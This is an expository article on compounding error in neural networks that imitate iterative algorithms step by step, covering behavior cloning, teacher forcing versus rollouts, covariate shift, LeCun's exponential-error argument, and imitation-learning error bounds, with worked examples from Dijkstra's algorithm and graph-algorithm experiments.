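# Compounding error when neural networks imitate iterative algorithms

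## What it means to imitate an iterative algorithm

Compounding error is the growth of a system's error over a run in which its earlier outputs feed into its later inputs. It is a persistent problem for neural networks that imitate a procedure one step at a time. Such a network can match almost every step when the steps are tested individually, yet still finish a long run with the wrong answer. An early case was a self-steering van in the late 1980s. The same problem now occurs in language models that write out long calculations or work on a computer for hours.

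An iterative algorithm repeatedly applies one update rule to a state until it stops: s(t+1) = F(s(t)), where s(t) is the state after t steps and F is the rule. The state is whatever the rule needs from the work so far. In long division, for example, it consists of the quotient digits found so far, the current remainder and the place reached in the number being divided.

### Dijkstra's algorithm on four nodes

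Edsger Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm is a small example. It works on a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by connections (edges), where each edge has a length. Dijkstra (1959) described the algorithm in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* as two operations that alternate until they reach a target node. The version here continues until it has found the distance from the starting node to every other node.

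The algorithm keeps a provisional distance from the start to every node, initially zero for the start and infinity for the rest. At each step it visits the unvisited node with the smallest provisional distance, then lowers the distance of any unvisited neighbour that has a shorter route through that node. It never changes the distance of a visited node. This is safe as long as no edge has a negative length, because any route found later would be at least as long.

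Take four nodes A, B, C and D, with edges A–B of length 4, A–C of length 1, B–C of length 2, B–D of length 1 and C–D of length 5. Starting from A, the run goes like this:

| Step | Node visited | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | A | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Each row, together with the list of nodes visited so far, is a state. Going from one row to the next is a step, and the whole table is a trace. At step 2, the distance to B drops from 4 to 3 because the path through C (1 + 2) is shorter than the direct edge. At step 3, the distance to D drops from 6 to 4 in the same way.

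Now suppose that an imperfect copy of the algorithm visits B at step 2 instead of C. B's distance of 4 becomes final, and D gets 4 + 1 = 5. The copy then visits C, followed by D, and ends with 4 for B and 5 for D instead of the correct 3 and 4. One wrong choice in four has made two of the four distances wrong, although every later choice was correct for the state the copy was in.

The true algorithm visits nearer nodes first, so it never marks a node at distance 4 as visited while a node at distance 1 is still waiting. If an error puts a network in that state and it was trained only on correct traces, its training included no example of how to continue. This difference between training states and the states of an actual run is usually called covariate shift.

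### Training on the expert's states, running on one's own

In the literature, the expert is the source of the correct steps, which can be an algorithm, a person or a stronger model. The imitator is the network that copies the expert. The horizon, T (some papers write H), is the number of steps in a run.

The simplest training method is behavior cloning. The experimenter runs the expert on many problems, cuts each trace into pairs of a state and the expert's next action, and trains the network to predict the action from the state. The four-node trace above yields four such pairs. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) applies this method to Dijkstra's algorithm and five other graph procedures. For Dijkstra, 900 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes yielded 22,586 training pairs, with a horizon of about 25 steps.

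The imitator can be tested by teacher forcing or by rollout. In state s(t) the expert takes action a(t), and the update rule U gives the next state, s(t+1) = U(s(t), a(t)). The imitator π maps a state to an action. Teacher forcing gives the imitator the expert's state at every step, regardless of its earlier answers, and teacher-forced accuracy is the share of steps at which π(s(t)) = a(t). A rollout gives the imitator only the expert's starting state, and its own actions produce every later state through ŝ(t+1) = U(ŝ(t), π(ŝ(t))), where ŝ(t) is the state the rollout has reached at step t. A wrong action in a rollout therefore affects the imitator's next input, whereas under teacher forcing the next input is still the expert's state.

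Podstawski's results show that a model can choose the right action in most of the expert's states and still fail most of its own rollouts. He fine-tuned two small language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on 150 new graphs. On Dijkstra's algorithm, they chose the right action in 84% and 87% of the expert's states, but only 13% and 17% of their rollouts ended with every distance right. In the failed rollouts, the first wrong action came, on average, between the fourth and fifth steps. The models did much better on breadth-first search, a simpler procedure that explores a graph outward from the start and ignores edge lengths. They got 97% to almost 100% of steps and 95% to 97% of rollouts right.

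A 25-step rollout succeeds only if every choice is right, so its success rate would fall below the step accuracy even if errors had no influence on later errors. The gap between the two on Dijkstra therefore does not prove that the models got worse in states produced by their own earlier choices. Podstawski makes this point, and uses measures such as the position of the first error to distinguish early, persistent failure from late slips.

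Teacher-forced scores can also rank two networks in the wrong order. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compares networks that predict a four-legged robot's motion step by step, some trained with teacher forcing and others on their own rollouts. The teacher-forced networks were slightly more accurate one step ahead, though only in six of ten recorded episodes. At 368 steps, their error was 5.9 times that of the other networks, and they were less accurate in all ten episodes. When trained for longer, they did worse at that range than a forecast that the robot would stay in its last known state.

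### Why a language model is an imitator

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is behavior cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the update rule appends that token to the text. The expert is whoever wrote the training text. Standard training is behavior cloning with a logarithmic loss. It minimises the sum of −log π(a(t) | s(t)) over the corpus, where π(a(t) | s(t)) is the probability that the model gives to the writer's actual next token. Generating text is a rollout, since the model then continues from its own tokens. Language researchers use "exposure bias" to mean the mismatch between generation and training, where the model continues from the writer's tokens.

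Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the same equivalence in the formal terms of sequential decision problems, with the length of the text as the horizon. They also note that text, unlike many other states, contains its entire past. When Dijkstra's algorithm overwrites the 4 at node B with a 3, the 4 is lost. A language model can only append, so even if it writes a correction, the mistaken line stays in the input for the rest of the run unless an outside program removes it.

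Imitating an algorithm also differs from imitating human text in what the expert can provide. Anyone can compute the right next step of Dijkstra's algorithm from any state, including a corrupted one, but nobody has a record of how the author of a web page would have continued after a model's odd sentence. This difference matters because some remedies for compounding error need the expert's advice in states that the imitator has reached.

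### Where the carried state lives

The carried state is whatever passes from one step to the next. It can be stored in an external program, in text or in the network's hidden activations, and what can go wrong depends on where it is stored.

Podstawski's setup uses an external program. The model reads a description of the graph and the current state and writes one line with its action. The program applies that line and produces the next description, so the state is carried forward without copying errors. But the program also applies wrong choices, as long as the line is correctly formatted. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the line also includes the new distances, so the model can still make arithmetic errors. The description may also omit something that the expert used. Rohatgi and colleagues mention the case of an expert whose choice depends on the full history while the imitator's depends only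 on the current state, a mismatch that more training data cannot fix.

When the carried state is text, the model must also maintain that state itself, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, where it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the context as memory in which the model stores intermediate states. In its tests, older and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 lost much of their accuracy once a question involved a chain of two updates, while GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 model held up, particularly when they wrote out their steps. A model that works through the four-node table this way must copy every unchanged entry and take its numbers from the latest row rather than an outdated one above it. It can fail at either task even when it knows the rule perfectly. Whether an error then grows or fades depends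 on how strongly each step reacts to changes in the one before. Li and Duan (2026) use this sensitivity to measure stability in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*.

A looped transformer runs one block of layers repeatedly, and each pass starts from the hidden activations, the numbers inside the network, that the last pass left. People cannot read this state directly, and nothing forces it back to an exact value between passes, so it can drift. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) tracks TRM, a looped puzzle solver, after it has found the solution. Within five more updates, the change per update shrinks to 3% of the size of the state. It then rises back to 10% and stays there, and the network loses solutions it already had. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) also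 attributes failures at high loop counts partly to late drift.

Different failures can produce the same falling accuracy curve. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) distinguishes three: the network never computed the answer, computed it and lost it, or holds it in a form that later steps cannot use. The paper's example of the third is a maze-solving network that never loses a maze once solved. Freezing each pixel as soon as its answer appeared left the network unable to solve any of 32 mazes, while freezing each pixel four iterations later let it solve all 32. Evidently, an answer can be readable before the rest of the computation can use it.

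Real systems often mix these arrangements. The baseline networks in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) predict the algorithm's intermediate state at every step and take that prediction as input at the next. They also pass hidden activations from step to step, so an error can carry over through either the predictions or the activations.

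### The van that had to learn to recover

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces the study of imitation learning to Dean Pomerleau's work on autonomous driving at Carnegie Mellon University. His paper *ALVINN* (1988) describes a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network used a coarse camera image and laser range readings to choose one of 45 steering directions. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, it came within two units of the correct direction on about 90% of new simulated images. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

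Pomerleau wanted to train the network on real roads by recording a human driver, but he expected that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also need examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake. A competent driver stays in the centre and so provides hardly any.

Two years later, Pomerleau solved this by generating the missing examples. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, software made 14 altered copies of each camera image, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each copy, it also changed the driver's steering direction to one that would bring the van back. With these copies, about five minutes of human driving was enough to train the network, which went on to drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

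Some unfamiliar images had causes other than the network's own errors. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* also mentions networks that trained on simulated roads with gentle bends and then failed at a sharp real one. This is an ordinary mismatch between training and test, which would have occurred however well the network had driven up to the bend. Compounding error is only the part of the mismatch that the imitator's own errors cause.

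The van finished its path with a network that scored about 90% per image, yet most of Podstawski's Dijkstra runs went wrong at 84% to 87% per step. The scores are not strictly comparable, since Pomerleau's allows a tolerance and comes from simulated images. A likely reason for much of the difference is that the network can use the next camera image to correct a slightly wrong turn, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm never reopens a node.

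Four lines of research now address this problem. Imitation learning theory concerns how far an imitator falls short of its expert as the horizon grows, and how many recorded runs it takes to prevent that, as in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). Neural algorithmic reasoning trains networks on the traces of textbook algorithms, 30 of which are in the benchmark by Veličković and colleagues. Algorithm distillation trains a sequence model on the full learning histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm, so that the model imitates the learning procedure itself. Research on language-model agents covers models that act through software tools, where every action changes what the model reads next.

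## From the error rate of one step to the failure rate of a whole run

In the simplest model of a long run, the imitator gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single wrong step makes the whole run fail. A run of T steps then succeeds with probability p^T.

| Step accuracy (p) | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Run length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
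| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column is T = ln(s)/ln(p), the solution of p^T = s, where s is the required success rate. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to convert a model's step accuracy into a feasible run length. When errors are rare, this length is almost exactly inversely proportional to the error rate, so raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible run about ten times longer. However, a 99% success rate over 1,000 steps allows only about one error in 100,000 steps.

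A version of the formula holds even if the errors are not independent. *ROTE* (Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari, 2026) defines ε(j) as the probability that step j is wrong given that every earlier step was right. The probability of a flawless run is the product of 1 − ε(j) over all steps.

This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Only errors made after a correct beginning enter the product, and with a deterministic expert those errors all happen in the expert's own states. Whatever an imitator does in unfamiliar states after its first mistake, it cannot lower the share of flawless runs. It can only change how badly the failed runs end, and how many of them still reach the right answer. (A network that also carries hidden activations is an exception, since these can drift while every output is still right.)

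### LeCun's argument and its premises

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same formula in a well-known argument against autoregressive language models, which generate one token after another. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions. He later repeated the argument in New York, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

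Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three premises: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error is repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They cite evidence that only about 5% to 10% of tokens, the key tokens, depend on distant context, and they expect the error rate on the rest to approach zero as context builds up. If k of n tokens are key tokens with error rate e_key, and the rest have error rate e_non, the probability of getting every token right is (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k). A text of 1,000 tokens, with a 1% error rate on 90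 key tokens and no errors on the others, is entirely correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens have a 1% error rate.

But if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the success rate still decays exponentially, only more slowly. The decay stops being exponential only if k grows more slowly than n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the success rate falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, the success rate levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slow growth as a hypothesis and describe their work as a synthesis of other people's evidence. Slow growth seems more plausible for an essay than for an algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm has to choose a node at every step, so the number of key decisions grows in proportion to the length of the run.

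On repetitive tasks, the error rate per step can also rise with length. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five models three such tasks: shifting every letter of a string by one place, adding long integers, and multiplying strings of quantum operators. They measured how often the entire output was right at each length. None of the 19 accuracy curves fit a constant error rate with independent errors. Accuracy stayed almost perfect at short lengths, then dropped faster than exponentially around a length that ranged from 7 to 344, depending on the model and the task.

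Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. That may be true, but errors in the output cannot explain the drop, because their score counts only flawless outputs, which contain no earlier errors for the model to react to. Longer tasks must raise the error rate in some other way, perhaps through mistakes in the reasoning that a model produces before its answer.

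Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that errors can build up before any wrong token appears. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They assume that it is slightly off for every token, that these small errors add up over the context, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, the model still outputs the right token, so choosing a discrete token works as error correction.

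Raju and Netrapalli's formula for accuracy at length c has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A p^T curve through the same middle point would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. In tests with eight tasks, three models and 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted most of the curves well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted once the prompt forced the model to follow a fixed procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been switching methods between lengths.

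Other results are closer to a constant rate. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* tested five models on runs of 5 to 50 steps, and Chapra and colleagues report that p^T explains over 90% of the variation in accuracy on two of their three tasks. They estimated p from the run results, so the fit tests the curve's shape, not whether measured step accuracy predicts run accuracy. The fit is also uneven. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a task of rearranging a small grid, the fitted p of 0.929 predicts 48% success at 10 steps and 2.5% at 50, but the model scored 25% and 10%.

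*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gives a cleaner check, using arithmetic procedures of different lengths. Across ten models that showed their work, the average share of steps completed before the first error fell from 88.8% in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step ones. A constant step accuracy of 96.1% would give 88.8% for the 5-step procedures and about 25% for the 95-step ones, which is close to the measured result. However, error rates may rise in some of the models without this being visible in the average.

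Of the three premises, the one that errors are permanent matters most. Miranda suggests comparing p^T with a model in which a run can move off track and back. If a run on track has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step, and a run off track has a 10% chance of returning, the share of runs on track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. Miranda expects recovery mainly in systems with a verifier, such as a proof checker that rejects an invalid step and lets the model try again. Arbuzov and colleagues also point out that language models routinely revise earlier statements as they write.

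Models sometimes reach the right answer after a wrong step. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, seven of the models answered 12% to 20% of all problems correctly despite an incorrect intermediate step. Chapra and colleagues found that 14.5% of correct answers followed a wrong step. They think many of these were luck, because they found no valid alternative route to the answer in 20 such cases from their hardest task. The figures are therefore upper limits on how often the models actually repaired their errors.

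Part of the dispute is about what e means. LeCun's slide shows the correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all possible token sequences. Read literally, this means that a token outside the small tree has no correct continuation, so recovery is impossible by definition. But then e counts only mistakes that no later token can correct, and this rate could be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes, which include those the model later corrects. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant raises a related objection, arguing that text unlike the training data can still be coherent and true.

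LeCun's formula is therefore correct for a process that meets all three premises, but it cannot show that language models in general meet them. It better describes a network imitating an algorithm that never revisits a decision, with no checker to catch mistakes.

### Six graph algorithms, step by step and end to end

Podstawski measured step accuracy and run accuracy separately on the same 150 test graphs, so p^T can be compared directly with the accuracy of complete runs. For each of two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Podstawski trained a separate set of added weights on each algorithm. Without this training, neither model completed a correct run in 1,800 attempts, and asking for a short rationale before each action did not help.

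The six algorithms differ in what the model must decide. In breadth-first and depth-first search, it lists the newly discovered neighbours to visit later. In greedy colouring, it gives the current node a colour that none of its neighbours has. In Prim's and Borůvka's algorithms, it adds one edge at a time to build the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. In Dijkstra's algorithm, it picks the next node and updates the distances. An external program applies each action, and a run counts as exact if its final answer matches that of a reference implementation.

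The table compares the results with p^T, where p is the measured step accuracy and T is the average run length of 24 or 25 steps.

| Algorithm | Llama: steps right | Llama: p^T | Llama: exact runs | Qwen: steps right | Qwen: p^T | Qwen: exact runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97% | 97% | 97.0% | 46% | 95% |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% | 96% | 96% | 97.0% | 46% | 94% |
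| Colouring | 98.8% | 73% | 80% | 99.2% | 82% | 86% |
| Borůvka | 92.7% | 16% | 21% | 92.9% | 17% | 25% |
| Prim | 93.9% | 21% | 41% | 87.7% | 4% | 15% |
| Dijkstra | 83.5% | 1% | 13% | 86.7% | 3% | 17% |

Run accuracy was around 70 percentage points lower than step accuracy for both models on Borůvka's and Dijkstra's algorithms. Yet it was at least as high as the predicted p^T in essentially all twelve cases, and often much higher. If errors caused further errors often enough to ruin runs that would otherwise have succeeded, some of the results should fall below p^T.

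### Why the runs beat the prediction

Qwen's surplus on breadth-first search is the largest, mostly because its errors cluster. Podstawski also ran each model with a program that replaced any wrong action with the right one and continued. Qwen needed an average of 0.77 corrections per graph, or about 115 over the whole test set, but only 7 of its 150 unassisted runs ended with the wrong answer. If nearly all the errors fell in those seven graphs, Qwen got about 16 of some 25 steps wrong in each.

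These errors all occurred in the expert's states, because the program had repaired every earlier error. One wrong action therefore could not have caused the next by changing the state, so something about the graphs must have been hard for the model.

When errors cluster in a few runs, many more runs can succeed than p^T predicts. Suppose a model is perfect on 95% of graphs and gets only 40% of steps right on the other 5%. Its average step accuracy is 97%, for which p^T predicts 47% success over 25 steps. But 95% of its runs succeed, because all the errors fall in the other 5%, where most of them occur after the run has already failed. More generally, for runs of the same length, the average of p^T over easy and hard cases is never lower than p^T calculated from the average p.

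For Dijkstra's algorithm, the surplus instead comes mainly from how ties are scored. When two unvisited nodes are equally far from the start, visiting either one first gives the same final distances, but only the reference implementation's choice counts as a correct step. The other choice doesn't lower the run score, which depends only on the final distances. Such ties are likely in Podstawski's graphs because the edge lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 10.

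His measure of prefix survival, the share of runs whose first k actions all match the reference, supports this explanation. For Llama on Dijkstra's algorithm, it averages 15.5% over all positions. Runs that went wrong had about 3.5 correct actions first, which accounts for 10 to 12 percentage points of that average. If the 13% of runs with exact answers had matched the reference throughout, they would have added 13 points, bringing the average to at least 23%. Most of them must therefore have departed from the reference and still ended with every distance right.

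Ties can also lower a model's score. A graph may have several minimum spanning trees, and Podstawski's run score counts only the one that the reference produces as correct. Some of the failures on Prim's and Borůvka's algorithms may therefore be valid solutions. Even the runs that he scored as wrong usually kept most of the reference edges.

### Telling accumulation from a rising error rate

Because p^T alone produces a gap between step and run accuracy, only other measures can show whether one error makes others more likely. Podstawski recommends three, but they are not equally informative. The number of corrections per run is the step error rate multiplied by the run length. For Llama on Dijkstra's algorithm, 16.5% of 25.5 steps is about the reported 4.19. This number adds nothing to the step score on its own, but comparing it with the number of failed runs is useful, as in Qwen's breadth-first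 search.

The position of the first error shows whether the error rate changes during a run. On Borůvka's algorithm, Llama got 7.3% of steps wrong. At a constant rate, the first error in the runs that had one would come at about step 9 on average, but it came at step 20.7. Llama was evidently much more likely to fail near the end of a run than at the beginning. Working from its own states cannot explain this, because those states match the expert's until the first error. The late choices in Borůvka's algorithm appear to be harder for the model. On Dijkstra's algorithm, the first error came at step 4.5, slightly earlier than the roughly 6 steps expected at a constant rate.

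To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to measure the error rate at each position twice, once on the expert's states and once on states from the imitator's own rollouts. If both curves rise together, later steps are harder. If the second curve is higher than the first at the same position, the imitator's own states are causing additional errors. Both curves must use the same problems, because runs that have already gone wrong contain disproportionately many hard cases. Inserting an error into a randomly chosen correct run avoids this bias, and researchers use the same approach to measure self-conditioning in language models.

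When a network is scored on states it produced itself, the correct action is the one the expert would take in that state, which may differ from the action at the same position in the original trace.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using questions that need four linked steps, such as finding an author's country and then a political party founded there in a certain year. Models answered each step given either the correct earlier answers or their own. Without written reasoning, they got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time when given their own answers, 4.7 percentage points more than when given the correct ones. GPT-5.4's error rate rose from 15% at the third step to 34% at the fourth, so most of the rise came from a harder last step. The 4.7 points probably overstate the damage to the models' reasoning, because a fixed answer key marks an answer wrong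 even if it follows correctly from a wrong earlier answer.

Arora and colleagues found a larger effect in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Their baseline was its average error per token on human-written text, multiplied by the length of the output. Total error on the model's own text exceeded this baseline by 61% when the model always chose the most likely token and by 39% when it sampled from its predictions. The total grew almost as fast as the square of the length. The expert was another version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, and its predictions may be unreliable on the strange text that a failing model produces.

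## Leaving the states the expert visited

Bagnell illustrates covariate shift with a racing video game. A person drives around the track while a program records each screen image and the steering angle. A linear model then learns to predict the angle from the image. It predicts well on the training images and nearly as well on held-out ones, which rules out overfitting. But when the model drives the car, it fails three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra recordings fixes this.

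The failures develop gradually. The model steers a little differently from the person, and the car leaves the centre of the road. The next image shows the road from a position that is rare in the recordings. Training minimises the average error over the recorded images, so it does little to limit the model's error on rare images and nothing to limit it on absent ones. The model is now more likely to make another error, which can take the car to the edge of the road, where the person almost never drove.

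Since the share of flawless runs depends only on first errors, covariate shift of this kind matters for how much the other runs cost.

### How an error rate of ε can cost T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this cost can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε(t) be the probability that the imitator disagrees with the expert at step t, given the states that the expert visits, and let ε be the average of ε(t) over the run. The imitator makes its first error at step t with a probability of at most ε(t). From then on it can lose at most 1 per step, or T − t + 1 in total. Its expected extra cost is therefore at most

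Σ ε(t) · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε(t) = T²ε.

The bound T²ε has two factors of T because there are T chances to make an error, and each error can affect up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. If each error affected only the step on which it occurred, the expected cost would be at most Tε = 0.1.

A process with three states and two actions, a and b, is enough to reach the bound:

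| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On track | Off track | a |
| On track | On track | Off track | a |
| Off track | Off track | On track | b |

A step has a loss of 1 if it ends off track and 0 otherwise. The expert always takes action a, so it stays on track and its total loss is 0. Its traces contain no examples of action b, so suppose that an imitator trained on them keeps taking a even when it is off track. Suppose also that the imitator wrongly takes b at the start in 10% of runs and makes no other errors while on track.

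Averaged over the expert's 100 states, the imitator's error rate is 0.1/100 = 0.001. But in 10% of runs it makes a mistake at the first step and at every step after that, so the expected number of mistakes per run is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals T²ε. Its accuracy would be 99.9% under teacher forcing, but in its own rollouts it chooses correctly only 90% of the time.

In this example, all the errors come at the start, where they do the most damage. If the imitator instead had a 0.1% chance of an error at each step while on track, 9.5% of runs would go off track and the expected cost would be 4.9. That is about half the bound, but still 49 times 0.1.

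### Errors that persist in familiar states

Unfamiliar states are not the only way to get quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. The expected number of mistakes in a rollout is

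T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

The same formula describes a network that copies one bit from step to step and flips it with probability ε each time. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, it gives 4.7 wrong bits on average, compared with 0.1 flips. Yet this network never meets an unfamiliar state. Both 0 and 1 can be common in its training data, and it copies either one with 99.9% accuracy throughout the run. The mistakes add up because a faithful copy of a wrong bit is still wrong. (Over very long runs the share of wrong bits levels off at one half, since another flip restores the right value.)

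The expert would do no better after such a flip, because it would also copy the wrong bit. In the three-state process, the expert would return to the track in a single step. Recoverability is how little a single wrong action adds to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell measure it with a number u. Let C(s, a) be the expected cost of the rest of the run if the imitator takes action a in state s and the expert makes every later choice. Then u is an upper limit on C(s, a) − C(s, a*), where a* is the expert's own action in s. A small u means errors are easy to recover from. In the three-state process u is 1, and in bit copying it can be as large as T.

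They prove that an imitator's cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where ε is the imitator's error rate in the states it reaches itself. The proof starts with a run in which the expert makes every choice, then gives the imitator the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to all T. Each change adds at most u times the probability that the imitator disagrees with the expert at that step, and summing over the T steps gives uTε. For the three-state process, the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10, which equals the cost found before.

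A task's recoverability therefore does not protect an imitator that has never seen a recovery. The three-state process is as recoverable as possible, yet behavior cloning can still incur a total loss of T²ε there because the traces contain no example of action b. The training method DAgger can fix this by showing the imitator how the expert acts in the states the imitator itself reaches. It may help little when u is close to T, because the first wrong action already does the damage. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this limit for a related method.

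Dijkstra's algorithm behaves more like bit copying. In the four-node example, if a perfect execution of the algorithm took over after the early visit to B, it would also leave B at 4 and finish with two wrong distances. Most textbook algorithms don't need to check for states they never produce, so a perfect expert is often little help in recovering from them.

The value of u also depends on what counts as a cost. If only disagreement with the expert's choice in the current state counts, u is at most 1 for any task, because following the expert adds no cost. By that standard, every step after the early visit to B could count as correct. Bagnell similarly suggests treating the horizon T as the number of steps over which one mistake can spread. For a car that always returns to its lane within ten steps, T would be about ten, however long the journey.

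If only the correctness of the final answer counts, a failed run has a total loss of 1, however early it went wrong. The expected loss is then at most the probability of ever making an error, which gives a bound of Tε instead of T²ε.

### Counting demonstrations instead of errors

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. In practice, an experimenter chooses the number of demonstrations (recorded expert runs), and the error rate depends on that number. Analyzing imitation in terms of the number of demonstrations can lead to very different conclusions. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behavior cloning matches the expert perfectly after one demonstration on Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example. The same is true of the three-state process, where a single trace shows that *a* is the right action at the start,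 so an imitator that still gets it wrong 10% of the time has not learned what its data contained.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) bounded the imitator's error in terms of the number of demonstrations, n, using a property of the logarithmic loss. The sum of −log π(a(t) | s(t)) over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator makes all the recorded choices. Minimising the loss therefore selects the model that makes the complete demonstrations most likely, so the error over a whole run can be bounded directly, without adding up separate bounds for its T steps.

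They measure the error with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities P(τ) and Q(τ) that the expert and the imitator give to each possible run τ:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no run in common. If the expert is deterministic and the imitator departs from it at least once in a fraction q of runs, the distance lies between q and 2q. Foster, Block and Misra show that the distance is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. The expert must be one of these models. The horizon does not appear in this bound.

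In a simplified case, a million deterministic models are available, one of them is identical to the expert, and training selects any model that reproduces all 1,000 demonstrations. A model that goes wrong in a share q of runs passes this test with probability (1 − q)^1000. For q = 1.9%, that is about 5 in a billion, so the chance that any of the million models is at least this bad and still passes is below 1%. This holds whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000, because longer runs give a bad model more chances to fail during the demonstrations too, where the failure would rule it out. In the older bound, ε therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T as the demonstrations get longer.

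The remaining factor is how much reward a failed run can lose. If the total reward for a run is at most R and the expert is deterministic, the imitator's expected shortfall is at most a constant times R · log(|Π|)/n. With a single reward for a correct final answer, R is 1, and the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the horizon T. If reward accrues at each step, R is T, and the number needed grows linearly with T. The guarantee is weaker for experts that choose at random, as writers of text in effect do, because the bound then shrinks only as the square root of log(|Π|)/n.

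All this assumes that |Π| stays the same as runs get longer, as it does when the network uses the same parameters at every step. If the network has a separate model for each step, chosen from |Π₀| available models, there are |Π₀|^T combinations. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to T, so the number of demonstrations needed does too, in addition to any growth through R.

This also explains an apparent conflict with Rajaraman and colleagues, who proved that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of |S|T²/n, where |S| is the number of states. Their setting allows the expert a different rule at every step, so the imitator can't use what it learns about a state at step 5 to predict what the expert does in the same state at step 50. An iterative algorithm applies the same rule F at every step, so sharing parameters across steps is a natural choice.

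Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound holds even if the learner can ask the expert for the right action during its own n runs. The learner can do better if it knows how actions change the state. For this case, they give a method that copies the expert in every recorded state, and elsewhere chooses actions that keep the distribution of states close to the expert's. Its shortfall grows only as T^1.5. When a network imitates an algorithm inside an external program, the effect of each action is known because the experimenter wrote the update rule U. But the bound on the method's shortfall also grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a graph of 30 nodes.

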